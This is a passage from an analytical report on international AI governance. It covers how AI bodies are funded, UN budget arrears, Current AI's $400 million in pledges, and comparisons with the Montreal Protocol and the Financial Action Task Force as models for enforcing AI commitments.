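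Checking the reports would make the process more burdensome. Bogen and colleagues suggest asking companies to state which parts of a report outsiders have audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. This would add little to the OECD's workload and let readers tell audited claims from unaudited ones, but it might discourage some companies from filing.

### What GPAI may lose

A separate body gives ministers something to launch, chair and visit. GPAI was a personal project of Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, and they were still discussing its future at the G7 summit in June 2024. After the merger it became, in the words of Science|Business, "just another programme at the OECD". The ministers' meetings are the part most exposed to cuts, because their cost is outside the regular budget, the chair is expected to pay, and members can hold them less often if money is short. The council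 met in February 2026, but on the margins of the New Delhi summit. Ministers' meetings are associated with better compliance in the Toronto studies, so cutting them would be a poor way to save money.

However, GPAI had its leaders' attention from the beginning and still lacked steady money and a clear task. That attention helped it gain members but did not help much with the daily work. The OECD's regular dues and permanent staff probably help GPAI more with that work than a summit of its own.

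The experts' loss of independence is a more serious objection. They now belong to an informal community that the secretariat coordinates. Their groups' co-chairs can speak in the plenary but not vote, and a text can carry the GPAI name only if the plenary approves it by consensus, so any one of the 47 members can hold it up. The Safety Report did not need that consensus and could come out without American support. The OECD's defenders would answer that few governments listened to GPAI's experts when they were independent. Wyckoff expects the merger to give their work a direct channel into the OECD's recommendations to governments.

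Which of these matters more depends on the product. Governments are more likely to use a policy tool they have approved, but requiring their approval hinders an assessment of risks that some of them would prefer to play down.

GPAI's case does not support merging AI bodies in general. Less than five months after praising this merger, Wyckoff co-wrote *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which argued against consolidating global AI governance because a network can respond faster as the technology changes. The two positions are compatible because few pairs of AI bodies are as close as GPAI and the OECD's AI programme were. These two had the same host, the same founding principles and most of the same members, so combining them removed duplicate work with little political difficulty.

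## Money pledged and dues unpaid

Andrew Wyckoff thinks a new body like GPAI needs $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That is far less than the $400 million that funders announced in Paris for public interest AI, or the $3 billion that the UN Secretary-General wants for AI in poorer countries. But a donor can announce a large sum before deciding when to pay it or on what terms, whereas a guarantee requires the donor to decide both first.

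### Where the money comes from

Governments and donors pay for international AI work in four main ways.

| Route | AI example | Usual ways of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | The UN's regular budget | Members pay late, in part or not at all |
| Voluntary contributions | Grants from Germany, Japan and Spain to the UN's scientific panel | The donor never transfers the money, ties it to one purpose or loses interest |
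| Host budgets | Britain's staff for the International AI Safety Report | A new government has other priorities |
| Philanthropy and companies | The foundations and technology firms behind Current AI | As for voluntary contributions, and a donor may have a business interest in the result |

Funding from a host government has the best record in AI so far, as the Safety Report and Britain's own institute show, but that government can also end the work on its own.

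After a minister announces a pledge, a finance ministry has to find the money, a parliament may have to approve it, and lawyers have to agree a contract, which often releases the money in instalments. The pledge can lapse at any of these stages without any announcement. A government can count money it had already set aside, such as an existing aid programme for digital skills, towards its AI total. It can also restrict how the recipient spends the money. Britain gave its grants to GPAI's Montreal centre for particular projects, so they could not have covered a shortfall in funding for the secretariat's salaries.

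On paper, dues look safer than pledges. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes paying them as a legal obligation that a country accepts when it joins the UN. But no court collects them, and the largest debtors are also the largest contributors.

### Current AI and its $400 million

The Paris declaration promised a platform to support open data, models and skills. Current AI, a nonprofit launched at the summit, does this kind of work and had by far the most money attached to it. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) described "a $400 million investment" from the French government, AI Collaborative, other governments, foundations and companies, including Google, Salesforce, the MacArthur Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

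Descriptions of this sum have varied. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, wrote that the partners had joined France "to endow" the new body, which suggests money already paid in. By mid-2026, The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* described the sum as "total commitments" of more than $400 million. A commitment may be money received, a signed contract for later years or a letter of intent.

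The French government seeded Current AI with €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total committed so far. There seems to be no public account of how much each of the other funders promised or how much any of them has transferred, so outsiders can't tell how much money the organisation has. The commitments come to 16% of its target of $2.5 billion over five years.

Current AI made its first grants well over a year after its launch. They totalled $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the announced $400 million, and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The organisations are building datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and ways to audit AI systems.

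Part of this gap is reasonable. A new organisation has to hire people and choose projects before it can spend responsibly, and funders may have meant the money to last for many years. But spending 5% a year from a permanent endowment of $400 million would provide $20 million annually, six times the first round of grants. Ayah Bdeir, the chief executive, rejected the comparison with large budgets, telling an interviewer that "scale is not always the measure".

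Current AI has produced more than grants. It worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In Geneva it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face and Mozilla, assembled the chatbot in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as a model, safety tools or computing power. Current AI has also agreed to build open models with the Japanese company Sakana AI. It has produced more in eighteen months than the size of its grants suggests, partly because other organisations supplied much of what it needed in kind.

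Its funding also raises a question about independence, because it takes money from Google while trying to offer the public an alternative to big companies' AI. Bdeir says the backers are "funders", not investors, and expect no return. They can still benefit, because better open datasets in neglected languages are useful to any company that sells models. So far the money has not kept Bdeir from accusing large firms of building multilingual models to expand their markets "regardless of consent or context".

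### The fund for AI in poorer countries

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments asked the UN Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" to build AI capacity, meaning the skills, data and computing power a country needs to use AI on its own terms. An advisory body had recommended a global fund, but the governments asked the Secretary-General only to take that recommendation into account. Because the financing was to be voluntary, countries would not owe dues.

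The report requested from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, dated 2 July 2025, set out the needs, the existing funding and the options. It proposed helping every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. One annex, listed on the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Publications* page, is an overview of financing announcements for AI capacity from 2020 to 2025, which are much easier to collect than records of money received.

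The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* progress page marks the Secretary-General's submission of the report, due by 25 September 2025, as "Completed". That is accurate, since the Compact asked for options and the UN wrote them down. But when promises are judged by output, a promise to a country without computing power can count as met before anyone has paid to provide any.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund. UN News (2026) reported him saying that this was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company, which is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. The comparison implies that he wanted companies to contribute as well as states. The target equals nearly nine-tenths of the UN's regular budget for 2026.

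The fund has a proposed size, but as of December 2026 there is no public record of any government or company paying into it. Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. He leaves office at the end of the month, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for money. A related proposal, for a UN-supported network of centres that would exchange expertise on AI capacity, has made more progress. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres, probably because nominating an existing centre requires little of them.

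Large international funds take years to set up, and a voluntary fund also has to persuade each donor separately, when each has a reason to wait and see what the others give. Governments avoided this problem with the Montreal Protocol's fund, which helps poorer countries protect the ozone layer, by agreeing on donors' shares in advance. Nobody has proposed mandatory shares for the AI fund, and the Compact's wording gives the UN little room to propose them.

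Company donations would bring in money faster but would somewhat reduce trust. *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*, by the think-tank network Global Solutions Initiative, argues that any funding mechanism must guard against conflicts of interest, whether it is a single fund, a platform linking regional funds or a system for coordinating gifts in kind.

### A scientific panel "within existing resources"

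The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 without giving them their own budgets. In its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates". In UN budget language this means no new money, so the staff have to come from offices that already have other work. To keep costs down, members also limited the Dialogue to two days a year, alongside other UN meetings.

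The Assembly encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to fund anything more voluntarily, for instance by paying travel costs for participants from developing countries. It wanted these contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency". The panel only lists its donors, which may satisfy that wording but doesn't show whether one donor paid for most of the work.

The UN digital technologies office that coordinates the panel's staff also relied heavily on voluntary funding and had secured "only a handful of posts", according to the Global Solutions Initiative. The initiative called for clear and consistent rules on which donors the office may accept money from.

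The existing resources then shrank. For 2026 the Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Guterres had planned to cut 2,681 posts, or 19%. By October 2026 the Secretariat had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts, and he proposed cutting spending by a further 1.2% for 2027, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026).

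A budget authorises spending, but the cash depends on when members pay. In 2025 UN members paid 76.7% of that year's regular-budget dues (NDTV, *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account*, 2026). The UN ended the year with a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues. In May 2026 its head of management, Catherine Pollard, warned in a briefing that the cash would last only until mid-August (United Nations, *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*, 2026).

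It lasted a little longer, and then two large payments arrived. China had paid its full regular-budget assessment for the year, $641.4 million, by 1 September, and the United States paid $725 million towards its debt on 15 September.

| | Owed on 30 April 2026 | Owed at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, all members | $2.80 billion | $1.46 billion |
| United States | $2.04 billion | $1.31 billion |
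| China | $429 million | Paid for 2026 |
| Japan | $152 million | – |
| Peacekeeping, all members | $3.54 billion | $4.1 billion |
| United States | $2.25 billion | $2.95 billion |
| China | $870 million | Roughly $0.7 billion |
| Venezuela | $94 million | – |

The September totals are from an Indian diplomat's speech, reported in Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). China's peacekeeping figure is an estimate. The diplomat said two members owed about 88% of the peacekeeping total, and subtracting the American debt from that share leaves roughly $0.7 billion for the other member, almost certainly China.

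By 30 September 2026, 141 of the UN's 193 members had paid their regular-budget dues in full, five more than a year earlier. But the United States owes 22% of the regular budget and China 20%, so if both pay late, the UN is short about two-fifths of that budget even when the other 191 members pay on time. According to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), China did not finish paying until 27 December in 2024 and 29 October in 2025.

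The United States owes the UN money partly because their fiscal years differ, and partly because a 1994 law caps the country's share of peacekeeping costs at 25%, below the 26.15% the UN now charges. Much of the recent growth in the debt is deliberate. US officials have spoken openly of putting the UN on a "starvation diet", and the Trump administration has proposed ending most assessed funding for many UN bodies. Better administration at the UN would not change that policy. The one penalty in the UN Charter, that a state owing two full years of dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, does seem to have some effect. The September payment removed that risk for 2027 and left $1.31 billion outstanding.

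Money that arrives late in the year does less good than the same amount paid on time, because it cannot bring back meetings that staff have already cancelled. The UN may not borrow from banks, and salaries take about 70% of its regular budget, according to The National (2026). If the UN protects salaries, a cash shortage equal to 15% of that budget halves what remains for travel, meetings, interpretation and everything else.

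An old accounting rule made each shortage worse. The UN had to credit unspent money against its members' future dues, even when it had underspent only because some of them had not paid. It was returning money it had never received, and the credits reduced what it could collect the next year. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial of returning only unspent money that is backed by cash. The UN controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that the UN would otherwise have had to give back $420 million of its regular budget in January 2027. He compared the UN to a damaged boat that could now reach the coast for repairs.

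The AI panel has been partly protected because its donors' money does not pass through the regular budget. Its first report came out the day Ramanathan said regular-budget cash would run out by the end of August. The panel's protection may be temporary, because the UN owes the members no fixed sum. Governments may also reconsider the panel and the Dialogue when they review the Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. If Germany, Japan and Spain moved their funding to other causes, the panel would have to rely on offices that have just lost posts. The United States, which voted against the panel's members, would then have more influence over its work by withholding dues than it had with its vote.

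### The Biological Weapons Convention's lost day

The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975 that bans germ weapons, was short of cash by 2018 because some member states were in arrears and others were paying late. Their assessed contributions fund its annual meeting and a support unit of a few people in Geneva.

That year's meeting of the treaty's members lost one day of formal proceedings, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project. Delegates held informal talks that day without interpreters, which put a number of them at a disadvantage, most likely those who did not work comfortably in English. The unpaid dues of a few states therefore partly excluded delegates from other states that may have paid on time.

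The meeting also had problems besides money. Reaching Critical Will's *2018 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* records that members adopted their final report shortly after midnight on the last day, with almost nothing of substance in it. Experts had put forward proposals in August that had broad support, but delegates could not reach consensus on them, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics*. A full day with interpreters might have helped, but it would hardly have settled these disagreements.

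The members agreed to a working capital fund to remedy the cash problem. Donors contribute to it voluntarily, and the convention draws on it while waiting for dues. The fund later held about $630,000, a fifth of the value of Current AI's first grants. That was enough for officials to plan meetings in advance again. Reaching Critical Will pointed out that the fund did not solve the core problem, which was that a few states did not pay on time and in full.

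The convention also made its finances easier to see. The chair gave the 2019 meeting a report on the convention's overall financial situation, and the UN's Geneva office issues regular summaries of contributions, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists on its *Latest Information* page. Diplomats can look up which states are behind on their contributions, but nobody can do the same for the $400 million announced in Paris.

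### An illustration of one missing payment

The numbers in this example are invented, but the proportions follow the UN's. Suppose an international AI body has 40 members and a budget of $6 million a year, the middle of Wyckoff's range. Salaries take 70%, or $4.2 million. The other $1.8 million, or $150,000 a month, pays for meetings, travel, translation and testing. The largest member owes 22%, or $1.32 million. The body has no reserve and is not allowed to borrow.

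On 1 January the other 39 members all pay in full, which brings in $4.68 million. The largest member has not said when it will pay. If the director spends as planned, at $500,000 a month, $180,000 is left at the end of September and the body can't pay October's salaries of $350,000. A careful director therefore sets aside the year's salaries first, leaving

$4.68 million − $4.20 million = $0.48 million

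for all the other work. At $150,000 a month that money is gone in the first week of April. The staff stay in their offices for the rest of the year, but they cannot hold a meeting or pay for a test. If the missing $1.32 million arrives on 27 December, the accounts will show that every member paid in full that year.

If the missing $1.32 million never arrives, the second year is worse under the UN's old rule. The body has underspent its budget by that amount, so it must credit the sum to its members, which cuts their total dues from $6 million to $4.68 million. The 39 reliable members owe 78% of the smaller figure.

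| | Plan | Year 1 | Year 2, old credit rule | Year 2, new credit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash received | $6.00m | $4.68m | $3.65m | $4.68m |
| Salaries | $4.20m | $4.20m | $4.20m | $4.20m |
| Left for other work | $1.80m | $0.48m | None | $0.48m |
| What happens | Work all year | Other work stops in April | Salaries stop in mid-November | Other work stops in April |

The new rule would keep the second year from being worse than the first, but it would not restore the lost work. A reserve of $1.32 million would cover a late payment without any cuts, because the money arriving in December would refill it. If a member never paid, the reserve would be empty after one year.

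Spreading the dues more evenly would help in both cases. If no member could owe more than 10% of the budget, the missing payment would be $600,000, and the other work could continue until the end of August. The remaining 39 members would have to pay another $720,000, an average of about $18,500 each, which is roughly what the OECD charges a new member of GPAI.

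## The Montreal Protocol and the Financial Action Task Force

People who want stronger AI rules often cite two international regimes that have worked for decades despite late payments and changes of government. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a binding treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which governments set up in 1989, issues standards against money laundering without a treaty. Both regimes regularly check what each country has done, which no one does for the AI summits.

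### Numbers, dates and yearly reports

The ozone regime began with a text rather like the AI declarations. Under the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research and data but did not have to cut their use of any chemical, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). They agreed to binding cuts two years later in Montreal.

The protocol lists the chemicals it controls and sets a schedule for cutting each one. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. Later meetings changed the target to a complete phase-out by 2000, and then by 1996. Developing countries had a grace period in which their use could grow before the cuts began. They now have until 1 January 2030 to give up HCFCs, an early replacement for CFCs, apart from a small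 allowance for servicing old equipment.

A country's "consumption" under the protocol is its production plus imports minus exports. A government can therefore calculate it from the figures of its chemical factories, if it has any, and customs, without counting refrigerators. Import and export licences supply the customs figures, and the protocol's members credit the licences with much of the success in phasing out most of the chemicals.

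Every member has to report its figures each year, and failing to do so is itself a breach. The UN Environment Programme's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) records that 194 of 198 members had reported their 2024 data by the end of October 2025. The four that had not were Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe.

Panels of scientists and engineers advise the members. Their reports, unlike the International AI Safety Report, answer specific questions that governments have asked because a decision is due, such as how much a phase-out will cost. The members can then tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment", which takes effect automatically. Only a new chemical requires an "amendment", which is slower because each country has to ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, which replaced the older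 gases and don't harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. Ten years later, 176 of the 198 members had ratified it, according to AllAfrica's *Rwanda*.

The Ozone Secretariat, the Montreal Protocol's permanent staff, reported in November 2026 that the members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). There is no comparable evidence that any of the AI promises has affected the problem it was meant to address.

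Scientists can catch errors in reported figures by comparing them with the gases they find in the air, but this doesn't force anyone to correct the errors. They have found a persistent gap between the reports and the air measurements for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories give off when they make one of the HCFCs. At their meeting in November 2026, the members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

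### The fund for poorer countries

In 1990 the protocol's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries incur in meeting the schedules. The fund therefore helps countries do what they are required to do by a set date. China and India joined the protocol only after rich countries had agreed to the fund.

Members set the Multilateral Fund's budget every three years. According to the Fund, budgets have ranged from $160 million for 1991–93 to a record $965 million for 2024–26, and those up to 2026 total about $6.2 billion. Donors have paid less than that, partly because a budget can include money left over from the previous one. For example, $475 million of the $540 million budget for 2021–23 was new money, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022).

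Donors also fell behind in the early years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII* lists $151 million, or 22%, of the contributions agreed for 1991–96 as outstanding. Most of this was for 1996, and officials expected to receive the bulk of that money. The other $64.7 million was about 12% of the contributions agreed for 1991–95, and officials expected to recover only $1.4 million of it. The phase-out continued anyway, so a fund can evidently survive some unpaid shares if the rest arrives predictably.

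The latest round of funding was harder. AllAfrica reported that the expert panel put the need for 2027–29 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. In Kigali the members agreed on $695 million, made up of $360 million in new money and $335 million left unspent from before. The total is 57% of the panel's lowest estimate. Donors had a reasonable case for caution, since more than a third of the previous budget was still unspent, and Australia and the United States argued that that budget had far exceeded what was needed. Developing countries wanted the fund to match the panel's figures. Whoever is right about the amount, the members had a technical estimate and a deadline for deciding.

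### What happens to a country that falls behind

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. That gave countries a reason to join, because exporters would otherwise lose customers and importers would lose suppliers. In 1997, for example, the members banned trade in the pesticide methyl bromide with countries that had not accepted the amendment controlling it.

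The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* lets another member, the secretariat or the country itself start a case against a member country. A committee of ten members examines the case and looks for "an amicable solution". The country can take part in the discussion but not in drafting the recommendations. The full meeting of members then decides what to do. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, it can give help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

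In 2025 Israel reported itself for using 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, when its limit was 1.6, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*. Countries are more likely to report their own violations when the usual response is a request for a plan to return to compliance. Libya had broken its HCFC limits, submitted a plan, followed it and received a formal decision that no further action was necessary. Mali used more than four times its HFC limit in 2024 and will continue to receive aid if it explains the excess and says how it will return to its target.

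North Korea is the exception. It exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and promised to return to them by 2023. In 2023 it produced 24.77 weighted tonnes, though it had promised to produce none, and it ignored repeated requests for an explanation. In November 2025, after three cautions, the members suspended all trade in HCFCs with it, the first time they had used that penalty. The suspension came six years after the breach, which is a long delay when regulating a chemical and would be much too long when regulating AI models.

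The system has weak points even when members cooperate. Countries can ask to revise the baseline for their cuts. Eleven did so in 2025, and the members approved new HFC figures for Nigeria that roughly doubled its total for 2020–22. The old data may well have been poor, but a higher baseline also permits more use later. That same year, a dispute over one regional nomination kept members from agreeing on who should sit on the compliance committee, and they needed an extraordinary meeting in July 2026 to fill it.

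### How a country gets on the task force's list

The FATF's standards are 40 recommendations for countries, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. The task force and its regional partner bodies review countries in turn. A team of officials from other countries reads the country's laws, visits its ministries, regulators and banks, and writes a report that the members discuss before publication.

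The reviewers grade a country on whether it has the right laws and whether those laws work. If the results are bad enough and the country doesn't improve during a grace period, the task force puts it on a public "grey list" with an action plan for fixing the problems. The task force also keeps a much shorter "black list", which has for years included Iran and North Korea, and asks all countries to take extra precautions when dealing with those on it.

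The task force can't fine a listed country. The usual explanation is that the pressure comes from banks, whose own regulators expect them to check customers from risky countries more carefully and can punish them for letting dirty money through. A listing means more paperwork and legal risk for a bank on each transaction with that country, so the bank may raise its charges, delay payments or stop doing business there. Exporters and borrowers in the country then have a reason to press their government to change the law.

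### Whether listing changes laws

The political scientist Julia Morse has developed this explanation most fully. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argued that it depends on two conditions. Banks and investors have to trust the task force's judgement of countries, and listed countries have to compete for the money they provide. She tested the explanation on laws against financing terrorism, which the task force added to its work after 2001. She compared how soon listed and unlisted countries passed the laws the standards call for, and concluded that listing led countries to act sooner because of market pressure.

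Comparing listed and unlisted countries is difficult because the task force lists those with the biggest gaps in their laws, which therefore have the most laws left to pass. A listed country also gets a detailed action plan and regular visits from officials, so it might pass laws faster even if no bank reacted.

The results in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), like some earlier ones, cast doubt on the idea that the lists work through banks and the market. The paper was unfinished and its alternative explanations were preliminary, so it doesn't settle the matter. But the two findings are less opposed than the title suggests. Governments could respond to a listing because they expect banks to leave, because they are embarrassed in front of other finance ministries, or because a larger country pressures them. In each case the laws would change,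 even if the flow of money hardly did. The reason matters to anyone who wants to copy the design, since governments can be embarrassed in any field but banks can't put pressure on them in every field.

The task force wants countries to enforce their laws effectively as well as pass them. In 2022, it found that about three-quarters of countries had satisfactory laws, up from about a third ten years earlier, but many of those countries still did little that was effective against money laundering. A government can pass a law quickly to get off the list and then leave its investigators without staff.

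Poor countries also bear much of the cost. A bank loses little by giving up business with a small economy, and checks on a migrant worker's $200 transfer cost about as much as those on a large one. Morse's second condition implies this too, because a list puts the most pressure on countries that need foreign money and the least on those that supply it. Large financial centres can have serious money-laundering problems with little risk that banks will abandon them.

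### Why some organisations perform better than others

Both regimes have unusually clear tasks, but so do some organisations that achieve little. *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), by the Oxford political scientist Ranjit Lall, looks for a more general explanation in data on 53 international organisations. Lall measured performance with ratings from five evaluations by the governments of Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. These covered whether an organisation met its stated objectives, how cost-effective it was and how well it responded to the people and groups it dealt with. He also surveyed officials at all 53 about how free they were in practice to set policy without interference from member states.

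Organisations that were more independent in practice performed better. Formal independence was not enough, because governments can get around a charter with private pressure or conditions on funding. The link between independence and performance contradicts the common worry that international officials left to themselves will serve their own interests. Lall's explanation is that governments create an organisation for a shared purpose and later try to use it for national ones, but officials who want larger budgets and more influence usually do better if the organisation succeeds.

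His main example is a pair of UN food agencies, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization. Both have nearly universal membership, a mandate on food security and about 4,000 staff. In the combined British and Australian ratings of 50 organisations, the World Food Programme ranked eighth and the Food and Agriculture Organization fifth from the bottom.

Lall found two sources of real independence. One is a lasting alliance with others who have a stake in the work, such as charities or other international bodies, because they can defend it against a government. The other is technical complexity, which makes it hard for diplomats to second-guess the staff. According to the University of Oxford's *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory*, his later book extends the sample to 54 organisations and six sets of ratings and reaches the same conclusion.

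All five evaluators were rich donor governments, which may give higher ratings to organisations that work the way they like. The data also compare organisations at about the same time, so part of the association could run the other way, with governments leaving an organisation alone because it is doing well.

The task force doesn't fit this pattern well, because it belongs to its member governments and their officials review one another. It probably works anyway because its members care about the goal and most of the pressure falls on countries outside the core group. Under the same arrangement for AI, governments would have to put pressure on themselves.

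### What AI has in place of each feature

In their 2025 memo on the future of the AI summits, Velasco and colleagues, including Lall and Morse, credited part of Montreal's success to its clearly defined scope. A clear scope is the easiest feature to copy, because governments could decide to focus on the most capable models. The other features depend more on what is being regulated.

| Feature of the older regimes | Nearest equivalent for AI in December 2026 |
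|---|---|
| A few chemical producers | A few frontier developers, mostly American, but also models that anyone can download |
| Substitutes for the banned gases | None; safeguards lower the risk from the same product |
| Tonnes produced and traded | Computing power, and tests of capabilities |
| Measurements of the air | None |
| Reduction schedules with dates | The EU's computing threshold; the ministers' promised thresholds lapsed |
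| Expert panels that feed into decisions | Two scientific assessments, with no set decision to feed into |
| A fund tied to duties | A proposed $3 billion fund with no known payments and no duties attached |
| Trade limits with non-members | National export controls, not tied to any common rules |
| A procedure for countries that fall behind | None |
| Reviews of each country by its peers | None |
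| Public lists that banks act on | Private rankings of companies, with no group obliged to act on them |

AI looks promising for an agreement because it has few major producers. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so two governments could cover most frontier development. But they are rivals, and each sees AI, unlike refrigerants, as a source of military and economic strength. Models are also easier to spread than CFCs. Buyers use up CFCs and have to order more, but anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it without limit and send it abroad without going through customs.

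The availability of substitutes is probably the most important difference. American chemical companies came to support controls on CFCs partly because they expected to sell replacements that would keep their customers' refrigerators cold. AI companies can't sell a replacement that keeps all of a dangerous model's useful abilities and removes the dangerous ones, because finding and repairing software flaws takes largely the same ability as exploiting them. Safeguards and restricted access are partial substitutes. They let a company earn money from a model while keeping some uses away from most people, which is a reason to expect more cooperation on safeguards than on limits to capability. Substitutes can also create new problems. HFCs helped replace CFCs, but they warm the climate, and members of the ozone regime took until 2016 to agree on controlling them.

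The Montreal Protocol's formula of production plus imports minus exports would work quite well for advanced AI chips, which are physical goods from a small number of factories, but it works badly for AI capabilities. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed limit on arithmetic operations would allow stronger models each year. Tests measure capability more directly, but the safety institutes' joint exercises showed that results can vary widely with the test settings. AI also has no equivalent of the air samples that let scientists detect a hidden stock of a banned gas when it eventually leaks. A model that a company never releases may leave no outside trace.

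Governments could copy the Montreal Protocol's rule on adjustments almost unchanged, much as the EU has done with the computing threshold in the AI Act. Members of an international agreement on AI models could then tighten a test or threshold without ratifying the change, and would need ratification only for new subjects. The difficulty is getting governments to accept a binding text in the first place.

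The AI fund that the UN Secretary-General has proposed attaches no obligations to its money. Adding some, as the Multilateral Fund does, might help both sides. Poorer countries could get access to computing power or models, and donors would get those countries' commitment to common safety rules. But a poor country with no frontier developer has little to give up, so its commitment would do less for safety than a poor country's phase-out of CFCs did for ozone. Limits on chip sales to non-members could push richer states to join. American export controls show that such limits are possible, but the United States uses them to stay ahead of China, and a country can't escape them by accepting safety rules.

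Peer review requires officials who do similar jobs in each country. A former OECD chief of staff argues in IPS Journal that the Basel committee on banking works because it has such officials, and that AI has nothing like it because few countries have an AI ministry and those ministries can't investigate or punish companies. This is a little too pessimistic, since the safety institutes in the network have similar tasks and the EU's AI Office can fine developers. The institutes could begin by reviewing how each member tests models and what its government does with the results. The same article describes a useful rule from the OECD's convention against bribery. Members adopt a country's assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block it alone.

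It's hard to see who would do for AI what banks do for the Financial Action Task Force. The companies that rent out computing power could refuse service to a developer or country on a list. But the largest of them, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also develop frontier models, so they would be enforcing rules against competitors and sometimes themselves. Insurers, investors and government buyers have fewer conflicts of interest, but no regulator yet expects them to check an AI developer's safety record the way banks must check a customer's country.

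A list of countries would also put the pressure on those that buy AI from elsewhere, not on those that develop it. Both of Morse's conditions have to hold, and investors want to put their money in the United States, home to most frontier developers, whether or not it is listed. A list of companies fits her conditions better, because developers compete for customers, staff and capital. Its first entries could be the eight signatories that never published the framework they promised in Seoul. Governments have so far left such lists to nonprofits.

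**Independence.** Lall's finding fits the AI cases better than any of the mechanisms above. It matches the contrast between the independent International AI Safety Report and the Global Partnership on AI. The White House's order that the American testing centre stop publishing assessments is the kind of interference he describes, though the centre is a national body. AI is complex enough to give experts some protection from diplomats, but much of the expertise is inside the companies, and the institutes depend on those companies for access to unreleased models. An alliance with charities can protect a food agency from governments, but a testing body whose strongest allies are the developers it tests may gain independence from ministers only to come under the industry's influence.

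## The UN dialogue, the Shanghai organisation and the proposed frontier AI institution

No AI body has the combination of reporting duties, peer checks and penalties that kept the Montreal Protocol and the Financial Action Task Force working. Between July and September 2026, governments opened two more AI forums and proposed a third. The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Nine days later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for control of frontier AI, in which they raised the idea of a new international institution.

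| | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO | Finnish-Norwegian call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | All 193 UN members | 29 founding countries, including China and Russia | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission |
| Form | A two-day meeting each year | A treaty organisation with its seat in Shanghai | A political appeal, open to more signatures |
| Legal duties | None | Those in the founding agreement | None |
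| Main concern | AI governance in general, outside military use | Cooperation and governance, with an emphasis on the Global South | Severe risks from frontier models |

All three concern how states should govern AI, and nobody has ranked them or divided the work between them.

### Two days in Geneva

The dialogue's first co-chairs were the diplomats Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They held months of consultations on several continents before the Geneva session, then closed the first cycle on 8 September with an 18-page summary, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

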